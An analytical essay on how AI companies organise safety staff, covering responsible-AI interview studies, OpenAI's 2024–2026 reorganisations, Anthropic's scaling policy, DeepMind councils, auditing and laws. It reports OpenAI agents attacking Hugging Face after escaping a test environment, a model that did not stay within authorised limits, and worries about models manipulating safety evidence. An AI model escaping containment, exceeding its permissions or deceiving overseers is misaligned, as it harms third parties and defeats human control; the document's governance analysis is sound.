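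The board drew on research into "high-reliability organisations", which operate dangerous technology with few accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that its conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. A small group of experts advised on the shuttle's safety. Woods and Leveson both took part in the board's forum on safety programmes and later advised on NASA's reforms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts would be.

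The shuttle's later record cannot settle whether the reforms worked. It flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. If the chance of losing a shuttle had stayed at its average for the whole programme, two in 135, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been

(1 − 2/135)²² ≈ 72%

NASA would probably have had the same clean record even if the new authority had made no difference. A log of every waiver request would be more informative, especially if it recorded who objected, who decided, and whether later inspections showed the objection was right.

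## Ethics and safety teams inside AI companies

Researchers who study AI companies usually have to rely on what employees will tell them, whereas accident boards could read NASA's records and question its managers. Three groups of researchers interviewed people who worked on "responsible AI", the industry's name for efforts to make AI products fair, safe and accountable. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports the earliest interviews, from late 2019. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues attended about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 before they chose whom to approach. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports the latest interviews, from February to July 2023.

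These studies describe companies as they were at the time. They mainly cover problems such as bias and harmful content, with little on AI systems that might escape their developers' control.

| | Whom they interviewed | Where the staff worked |
|---|---|---|
| **Rakova and colleagues** | 26 people at 19 organisations; 21 of the 26 lived in the United States | In many departments, including product management, law, engineering and human resources; 14 worked on responsible AI without a team |
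| **Ali and colleagues** | 25 people, four of whom worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics | Some in responsible AI teams, others in teams for trust and safety or civic integrity |
| **Ahlawat and colleagues** | 26 people at eight companies; 18 of the 26 worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees | In product or engineering divisions, within groups that ran shared infrastructure or built internal tools |

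The people who agreed to talk may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, so at most one in six took part, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those with the worst experiences may have been the most afraid to talk or the most eager, so it's hard to guess how this biases the results. All three groups also asked interviewees to suggest others. In such a small field, some people may have spoken to more than one group, so the 77 interviews are weaker evidence than interviews with 77 separate people would be.

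### Near the products but outside the teams

In 2019, many people who worked on responsible AI did so on top of another job. Eleven of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed were volunteers. Some could not work out how to present this work in their performance reviews, and some risked their own promotion to investigate models that were about to launch. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers looked into possible bias.

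An employee who volunteers for ethics work reports to a manager who hired her to do something else. She may know the product well, but nobody has asked her to check it, and her pay depends on her other work. Some companies had created responsible AI roles inside product groups, but the researchers classed these as an emerging practice, less common than the practices most interviewees described.

By 2023 the larger companies had ethics teams with full-time staff. The teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied belonged to product or engineering divisions, so they look embedded on an organisation chart, but they were not part of the teams whose products they were supposed to improve. One interviewee's team had its own product managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find products to work on.

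An ethics team that sits inside a product division but outside the product teams gets few of the benefits of embedding. Its members are not present when another team plans a feature, so they depend on friendly colleagues to tell them about it. One interviewee found that product teams sometimes kept their launch dates secret. Another interviewee's team did not get access to a version of a product that matched what customers used, so it had to write its own programs to collect the product's output. The ethics team also lacks the protection of a separate office, because its managers work in a division whose main business is shipping products.

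Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. This is suggestive, but if half of all product managers knew of such a team, the chance that no more than one of six would know of it is

(1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%

so six replies cannot rule out that ethics teams were fairly well known.

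### Access by persuasion

Ethics staff had to persuade product teams to involve them, because no rule required the teams to consult them. A researcher whom Ali and colleagues call Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, tried to find out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. Ayesha needed engineers' help but worried about sending them too many messages.

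Others appealed to managers' fear of embarrassment. One person interviewed by Rakova and colleagues took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. Some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

Persuasion works best on people who already care. Interviewees in the two later studies spent more time with willing product teams, and some stopped working with teams that were indifferent or annoyed. That is an understandable use of a small staff's time, but it may direct scrutiny to the products that need it least. Suppose a company has five careful teams with 5 flaws each and five careless teams with 15 each. Ethics staff have time for only five teams and find half of the flaws in any product they examine. If they work with the careful teams, they find

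0.5 × 5 × 5 = 12.5 flaws

and if they work with the careless ones, they find

0.5 × 5 × 15 = 37.5 flaws.

These numbers are invented, but one interview shows why the problem is plausible. Siva, a director at a large technology company, bristled when the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted the company's fairness team. He said the company was well managed and such problems rarely surfaced. But academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias.

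This qualifies the argument that people talk more freely to advisers they trust. Trust got ethics staff into some projects early, but the people whose work they wanted to check still decided whether to involve them. A central office that could require every team to submit its product would at least reach directors like Siva, even if they told it as little as possible.

### Launch dates, targets and new bosses

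Both later groups of researchers found that product teams often consulted ethics staff too late. Interviewees had better experiences when a team came to them while it was still designing a product, which supports one of the main arguments for embedding. When a team came just before launch, with its model already trained, they had to look for something they could still fix. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had come to expect this and concentrated on late fixes instead of recommending that teams collect better data.

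Late fixes can be poor. One company introduced a list of blocked words across all its systems before public demonstrations of some important new products, and the list broke other systems. An interviewee at another company thought product teams would choose a quick patch nine times out of ten if the responsible AI staff were not involved.

Knowing about a launch early did not always help either. One company with well-defined AI ethics guidelines and a formal release process brought in an applied scientist three months before a major release, but told the ethics staff "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The staff could do useful work in those three months, but the launch date was fixed.

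Targets caused a different problem because many companies judged their teams by a few main numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. James, an intern interviewed by Ali and colleagues, worked at a company that made money by keeping people engaged. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it. He never saw strong enough evidence. The feature's benefit showed up in the company's figures every day, while the harm was spread among many people and might take years to appear.

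Ethics staff who responded by devising their own measures had problems too. When one of them recommended a tool for measuring how well a model worked for different groups of people, engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%. No law or accepted standard gave an answer. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that a misleading measure was a bigger threat than having none.

James also had three bosses during a three-month internship. Software companies reorganise often, and each change can separate ethics staff from the people who had learned to trust them. If an adviser needs four months to win a team's confidence, she has it for eight months out of 12 when the company reorganises once a year, but only two months out of six when it reorganises every six months. A written rule that teams must consult her would survive a reorganisation better than her working relationships would.

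Staff who raise ethical concerns can face serious personal risks. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to find a serious problem just before or after a launch and then have to act as a whistleblower without any protection. Ayesha, a woman of colour, felt she had to speak up about harm while remaining "thoughtful and diplomatic and graceful" when colleagues attacked her. Ali and colleagues think people from marginalised groups face more of this risk, partly because their own experience of discrimination draws them to the work. An independent reporting line might have given Dave a manager who wanted to hear bad news, though it would not have solved all of these problems.

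### When product teams listened

According to Ahlawat and colleagues, the law was the most effective way to change a product. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, it would override any amount of disagreement from executives. The ethics staff had found the problem and argued for the fix, but they relied on the legal department, a separate office, for the authority to require it.

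Some teams spent so much time on legal compliance that they neglected other work, such as explaining to users how a system made its decisions. One product manager said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work started if it hurt the product's results and skipping it carried no legal risk in the near or medium term.

The surveys that favoured values-based programmes covered employees' views of their own company's programme, so they need not conflict with this. Here the ethics staff already had the values but had difficulty persuading another team to give up something it wanted. A rule with a penalty is likely to be more useful for that.

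A public crisis also gave ethics staff more control for a while. During elections or unrest, product teams accepted changes they had resisted earlier. One engineer's emergency work on sensitive content led to a longer project, so a team can sometimes keep part of what it gains in a crisis. But the team may also start waiting for the next crisis before it pushes for changes.

A few companies had made ethics reviews compulsory. At one of them, the process was voluntary at first and staff had to ask teams to take part, until senior managers made the review a condition of release. A small minority of the people interviewed by Ali and colleagues described a similar system, in which projects were assessed at the start and "sensitive" uses went to a committee, much as Microsoft's central office reviews such uses. These interviewees mostly liked the arrangement.

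Compulsory review does not settle who decides when teams disagree. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive uses, but the product team saw them as an exciting feature to sell. The product team kept the feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere. This may have been a reasonable compromise, but only the product team was free to reject it.

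Many ethics staff did not want to make the final decision. Some told Ahlawat and colleagues that they could supply good measurements but did not know enough to weigh them against cost and usefulness to customers, which a veto would have required them to do. One staff member was frustrated when product teams gave up ethics for speed, yet thought product managers were the right people to decide.

People at a conference workshop run by Rakova and colleagues took the opposite view. The organisers gave 13 groups of four to six people a description of an imaginary AI company and asked what would improve it. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees and oversight committees to investors and the board, to have a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule for other reasons. These participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, and they did not have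 to deal with the consequences of cancelling a product. But staff who have never had any power may also have persuaded themselves that they don't want it.

Companies could learn more by tracking what happens to warnings. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a measure of bias exceeds its limit and managers approve the change anyway. If managers approved 30 of 40 such changes, they would have heeded a quarter of the warnings. The company could then compare that share before and after it moved its ethics staff, a comparison that can't be made from any of these interviews.

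### OpenAI closes two teams

Unlike most of the employers in the interviews, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains some of the most capable AI models. Its safety staff study how those models might cause catastrophic harm, so their work concerns the company's main product from the start. That ought to make them harder to ignore, but it also means a serious objection from them could delay the company's most valuable work.

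OpenAI's Superalignment team dealt with the long-term risks of AI. The company disbanded it in May 2024, according to Wired. Jan Leike, who had been running the team, resigned that week, as The Verge reported in *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had left earlier the same week. Leike's complaint, quoted in the headline, was about the company's priorities, not his team's place in the organisation.

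Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought OpenAI had started to change earlier. He told Fortune (2024) that his concerns began before November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Three board members who focused on the safety of highly capable AI lost their seats then. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

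Kokotajlo admitted that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes, and both men had left, so they probably saw the company more negatively than colleagues who stayed. But if he is right about the dates, the closure of the Superalignment team was more a result of the company's changing priorities than a cause of them. In that case, a different reporting line would probably not have kept the team open much longer.

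In February 2026 OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor to Superalignment. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned that July. A title like that doesn't by itself give its holder staff, a budget or a say in launches, though it may allow more freedom to think about distant risks.

### The merger of July 2026

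On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was bringing its safety and research teams under one leader. Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, would become vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, would replace him for the time being and report to Glaese.

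Most of the public account of the departure of OpenAI's head of safety comes from a memo to staff by Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, that Wired saw. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* both rely on Wired, so their agreement adds little evidence. But Chen also gave Wired a statement, so the company's explanation is on the record.

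Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made it harder to coordinate safety work. He said it was important for safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is the usual argument for embedding, and it's a good one for a company that releases models quickly. A three-week safety test takes up a quarter of the time between releases if the company releases a model every 12 weeks. If it releases one every six weeks, the test takes up half, and there will be more pressure to shorten it. If safety staff can start while researchers are still training the model, they may be able to finish the same test without delaying anyone.

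The change did less for independence, because Jain's boss, Glaese, was now responsible for research as well as safety. Whether that makes the safety staff an embedded unit depends on how much of the work they check is hers, which isn't clear from her title. She came from alignment research, which tries to make AI models behave as their developers intend, so she may understand a warning better than a product manager would. But like Boeing's chief engineer after 2019, she has some reason to defend her own department's work.

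According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. It therefore did not end a fully separate office, but probably moved safety staff from one research-led structure into one more closely tied to research. Comparing OpenAI before and after July 2026 would show little about the difference between embedded and independent staff.

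Several senior people left at about this time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams, as well as Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year. People leave for many reasons, so the departures don't show that the merger was a mistake. Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, had left to help found another AI company. But each departure leaves the remaining staff without someone who knew which executives would listen to a warning, much as James lost his contacts each time he got a new boss.

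### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, published by The Next Web. According to her article, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public.

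An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all reported to Jain. The Next Web added this reply to its article on 18 August and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

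In both accounts, senior people lead the work on separate kinds of risk, but the accounts differ on whether those people still make up a team. Engadget noted at the time of the July merger that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, hired earlier that year. That was before the end of July, so it doesn't show which account is right.

The name matters less than whether somebody looks at all the risks of a model together. Constantin wrote that no single team now held the whole picture. Here is why that could be dangerous, with invented figures. A company will release a model if the chance of a disaster is below 5%. Three specialists each assess one kind of disaster and each put the chance at 4%. Each of them would approve the model. If the three risks are independent, though, the chance of at least one disaster is

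1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%

which is more than twice the limit. Somebody has to do this sum, and also has to notice risks that fall between two specialities.

Jain could do that, since all the leaders report to her. If she does, and has enough staff to question their estimates, the new arrangement might be as good as the old one and bring specialists closer to the research. If she mainly passes on three separate approvals, OpenAI has lost something important even if the team keeps its name. Outsiders would need to see how the company reached a particular release decision to know which is happening.

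Both sides of the public dispute about the team seem to agree that a warning from these specialists goes to Jain, who reports to Glaese under the July arrangement. This reporting line matters more than the points in dispute, but the dispute has drawn attention away from it. A specialist whose warning Glaese rejected would need another route, such as the safety committee of OpenAI's board.

### What the dates can show

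Agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Wired had reported the merger on 10 July, and Heidecke had told staff that week that he was leaving. Critics could easily conclude from the timing that OpenAI weakened its safety organisation and lost control of its agents as a result.

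The new reporting lines are very unlikely to explain the attack, because the company had designed its test environment and decided how to monitor it before the changes could have had much effect. A claim that the coming changes distracted people would need its own evidence, such as a warning that sat unread because its recipient was moving jobs. The reported end of the Preparedness team came about two weeks after the attack, so it cannot explain the attack, though the attack could have influenced that decision.

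The earlier structure was in place when the attack happened, but that doesn't show it caused the attack either. So were many other things, including the software that was supposed to contain the agents and the company's schedule for training new models. To blame the reporting lines, an investigator would need to find someone who saw the danger and whose warning failed because of who her boss was, as the accident boards did at NASA.

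Mission Alignment closed five months before the attack, so the timing doesn't rule out a connection. But establishing one would require showing that the team's members had overseen such tests or would have objected to them, and the team's name is poor evidence of what they did.

Frequent reorganisations also make coincidences likely. Suppose a company reorganises its safety staff three times a year at random, and a serious incident happens at some unrelated moment. The chance that the incident falls within two months of a reorganisation, before or after, is

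1 − e^(−3 × 4/12) = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

so a critic would find a suspicious reorganisation more often than not. OpenAI's changes were not random, of course. The same pressure to release models faster could have led to both a merger and an accident, even if neither caused the other. Chen's own explanation for the merger was that the company was training and releasing models faster.

### A release that OpenAI shelved

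The merged organisation did later hold back a launch. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

The company wanted to sell the model but held it back after internal tests found a problem. Staff saw the flaw, reported it and were listened to, which met the conditions given earlier for stopping a flaw. This is some evidence that safety staff who report to a research leader can sometimes stop a release.

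But OpenAI was under heavy public pressure over the July attack, and another incident with a new model would have been very damaging. It might have made the same decision if its safety staff had worked in a separate office, or had hardly any influence. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the merged structure works well or badly. If it works well, the chance of shelving a model like this is 90%. If it works badly, the chance is 60%, because executives fear another scandal. Seeing the release shelved should then raise the observer's confidence that the structure works from 50% to

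0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

In a quiet year, a company with weak safety staff might shelve such a model only 10% of the time. Shelving it would then raise the observer's confidence to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a decision to stop is stronger evidence when nobody outside is watching. Interviewees had noticed the same pattern inside their companies, where product teams listened to them most during a crisis.

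It would help to know who first proposed shelving the model and who resisted. If Jain's staff recommended shelving it and Glaese agreed before the matter reached the chief executive, that would support Chen's claim that safety staff now had a more direct role. If executives decided after a meeting about the company's reputation, the decision would provide little evidence about reporting lines.

### California's allegations

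The state of California sued OpenAI in November 2026. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. It also claims that OpenAI broke its own policies and refused to give investigators detailed information about other incidents.

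These are one side's unproven claims in a complaint. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI maintained that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The company also says that it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state treats this as an admission that the monitoring had serious gaps, but OpenAI's account also conflicts with any suggestion that its managers knew about the attack and let it continue.

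The state says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is alarming if the company ran a few thousand tests and less so if it ran many millions, and the harm in each case matters as much as the number. As with recorded misconduct, a higher count may also partly reflect better detection.

The allegation most relevant to where safety staff should sit is that OpenAI, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment. If nobody noticed the signs, the company may have needed more people close to the tests, with better tools and enough time to look, and a separate office might have missed them too. If an employee noticed them and a manager ignored her, she needed a boss who did not depend on the tests going ahead, or the authority to stop them herself. Internal messages from those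 weeks could show which happened, if they come out in court.

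## What carries over to frontier AI developers

Older industries have had decades to learn where safety staff do the most good, and some experts want AI companies to borrow from them. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Mark Peters of the research organisation Battelle suggested adapting methods from nuclear safety. How much carries over depends on five differences between developing AI models and running a refinery or a space shuttle.

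### Safety work needs the same skills as other research

An oil company's safety expert and its drilling engineers have different training, but at an AI company, someone who studies why a model deceives its testers uses much the same methods as someone who makes it better at programming. Both train models, design tests and read long records of a model's behaviour, so people can move between the two kinds of work. In late 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved dozens of employees from building new models to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026).

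Many safety fixes are changes to the training itself, and a safety researcher who never trains models will soon lose touch with how her colleagues do it. Both points favour embedding safety staff in the teams that train models. But the overlap also makes safety work harder to distinguish from product work. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A research leader with a deadline can move her safety staff towards work that makes the model easier to sell, without anyone having to announce that safety work has shrunk. If those staff reported elsewhere, someone without her deadline would have to agree to the move.

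### A model can do harm before its launch

A safety review that begins with a request to launch an AI model comes too late to cover what the model does before release. An airliner must pass a long series of checks before it carries paying passengers, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Developers also use their newest models in their own work before they sell them. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI, studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that it was speeding up. Anthropic had not released the models behind the speed-up, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

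Safety staff who are present during training are better placed to act early, but only if they can stop the training. Embedded researchers would have to ask a manager to stop it, and that manager may have waited months for the results. A separate office can also act early if a rule requires its approval before training starts or before employees begin to use the model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed pre-training, usually the first stage of making a new model, from November 2026 to January 2027. He wanted better protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and higher alignment standards, and he said that no incident had prompted the delay. This shows that a company can halt work at this stage, but because Amodei gave the order himself, it is weak evidence on whether a safety officer could have forced the delay against his wishes.

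### New models arrive faster than reports

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The three latest internal models that METR studied finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so three models could finish training between two reports. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. But with a new model about every six weeks, 30 days is most of the time before the next one arrives.

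Short release cycles favour embedded staff, who don't have to wait for a team to send them its papers. A separate office could cope by reviewing the whole company at regular intervals instead of each model in turn. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers whole companies, including how they used and monitored AI internally, and METR designed the exercise so that it could be repeated on a schedule that doesn't depend on launches. A central safety office could likewise test every month whether the company's monitoring works, while embedded staff deal with each new version. SUBSAFE's auditors made a similar change in 1986, when they began to audit shipyards as well as ships.

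### Nobody outside the company certifies a model

No American agency has to approve each new AI model the way the FAA approves each new airliner design. The developer writes its own safety standard, decides whether it has met that standard, and can change it.

Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped an earlier pledge to stop training if a model's capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive's reason was that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if the company has a clear lead, or if all its competitors with such models have stronger safeguards. It may pause in other circumstances, but a safety officer who wanted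 a pause in a close race would have no firm rule to cite.

Two of the later versions changed how the company defines its threshold for automated research. The chief executive and the safety officer propose such changes and also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company's board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The Columbia board objected to a similar arrangement in NASA's shuttle programme. However, clarifying a vague threshold is different from waiving a clear one, and Anthropic publishes each change with a short explanation.

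The lack of a certificate favours a separate office, since no regulator is there to catch what the company's own staff let through. But it also weakens that office. Ethics staff at AI companies found that product teams gave way most readily to legal requirements, and where no law sets the standard, the office can cite only the company's own promises.

### AI systems do part of the research

Anthropic treats automated research as a risk in itself, because it could bring on other dangers very quickly. One way to meet the company's threshold is for progress to happen at double the usual rate. If computing power and efficiency normally each triple in a year, the usual improvement is ninefold, and doubling the rate means fitting two years' improvement into one:

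9 × 9 = 81

The threshold also requires that AI is plausibly responsible for much of the change and that further acceleration seems likely. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

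Faster research gives safety staff more to check. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive on average. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may judge their own productivity badly. But even with a much smaller increase, safety staff who review work by hand could check only a shrinking share of it.

They can use AI to keep up, though this brings other problems. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). At the workshop where Peters spoke, David Bates of Harvard worried that people will oversee AI less closely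 as it becomes more accurate. This would resemble the licensing effect, with AI in the risk officer's role.

Safety staff therefore need independent tools as well as an independent boss. A safety researcher who asks a model to summarise the evidence about itself depends on that model as much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme's engineers. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence at this stage, in case AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

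The company also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees or models. A central office is well placed to notice patterns across teams, but it will often need a team member to explain an odd entry.

### Who can stop a model

Three leading developers have given this authority to different people.

| | Who can stop a model | What they can stop | Their position |
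|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | Development and release | One is an employee with no stated reporting line, and the other runs the company |
| **Google DeepMind** | Review councils | Release, and large-scale internal use of some models | Senior managers lead them |
| **OpenAI** | The board's Safety and Security Committee, as well as the chief executive | Release | Committee members are directors, not managers |

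Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for carrying out the company's policy. The RSO approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, checks whether the work has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. Internal experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether it is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks that other companies' models create anyway.

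The policy has no rule for settling disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO, and sets no reporting line for the RSO. If the chief executive decides the officer's pay, the officer may find it hard to use that authority against him. According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took on the role in 2024. A co-founder is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, but one who is also chief science officer has a stake in the research he may need to stop.

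Anthropic made more careful arrangements for complaints. Staff can report violations anonymously to the RSO or to an executive who does not report to the RSO, and at least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the RSO. At least 200 employees also see the final Risk Reports without redactions, so executives would find it difficult to hide a dubious conclusion from everyone who could recognise it.

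Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company tests models for early signs of dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches an alert threshold, a body such as the Responsibility and Safety Council or the AGI Safety Council has to approve the response plan. A model that has reached a critical level cannot go on general release until such a body accepts its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. The councils don't depend on any one project's manager, but a co-founder has led one and the chief operating officer has co-chaired the other, so their leaders share responsibility for the company's success.

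The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is the most independent of these bodies. Under the company's April 2025 rules, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he names decides. The committee can then halt a release that managers have approved. OpenAI confirmed this power in commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025, so its executives cannot abolish the committee as easily as they can merge two teams. But the committee's clearest power is over releases, and the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so directors also need somebody inside the company to tell them when a test is going wrong.

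### Schuett's case for internal auditors

In a 2022 article, Jonas Schuett proposed that AI labs adopt the three lines model. He expected it to help them find risks that nobody was covering, manage other risks better, and improve the board's oversight of executives. His later article, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, focuses on the third line.

Internal auditors would examine whether the company's safety practices work, rather than test its models. For example, an auditor might take 50 alerts from the system that monitors AI agents and check how many someone read, how long that took, and whether a manager dismissed any without giving a reason. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs, and an auditor could have checked for this before anything went wrong. Schuett also suggests that employees could take their concerns to the auditors.

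He admits that auditors slow people down, that executives can win them over, and that auditing works only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem may be the hardest for AI companies, because few people who understand how to train these models have become auditors. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers do not judge the results, so they could confirm that the company wrote a Risk Report on time without checking whether the report's conclusions were right.

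### What laws and codes require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to prescribing a structure. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its division of responsibilities resembles the three lines model. A company can meet the code's requirement for support and monitoring by assigning them to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety would be an awkward choice for this role, but the company could choose someone else.

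California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers decide how to organise their safety staff. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers their internal governance and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. If an employee's job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, the law forbids retaliation against her for raising serious concerns. This helps safety staff in either structure, and may matter most to embedded staff, whose managers have the most to lose from a warning. But an employee may struggle to prove that her manager cut her bonus because of her report.

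GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes companies' own safety policies as a foundation for laws such as SB 53. The law penalises companies for breaking some of the promises in those policies, so a safety officer can cite a legal requirement. But a company can limit what it promises in the document the law covers. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calls this framework weaker than the main policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal use.

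The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A board committee would give other companies something like OpenAI's arrangement, but a committee without its own auditors or staff would know only what executives chose to show it.

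### Outside assessors at Anthropic

An outside assessor who works inside a company can have the same access as an employee without reporting to the company's managers. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in such assessors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These assessors report to their own organisations, so although the companies call them "embedded", they resemble staff of a separate office who work on site.

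OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early versions of its models, beginning with GPT-4. But testers who receive only a model cannot see how the company trained it or which employees objected.

Anthropic's first partner after the pledge was the consultancy Accenture, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has an interest in the industry's growth. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what assessors should see or how they should report it. It also stressed that it remained responsible for its models' safety, which is the right message for preventing a licensing effect if employees believe it.

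On 15 October, Anthropic announced a fuller arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

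METR can publish findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other assessors have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

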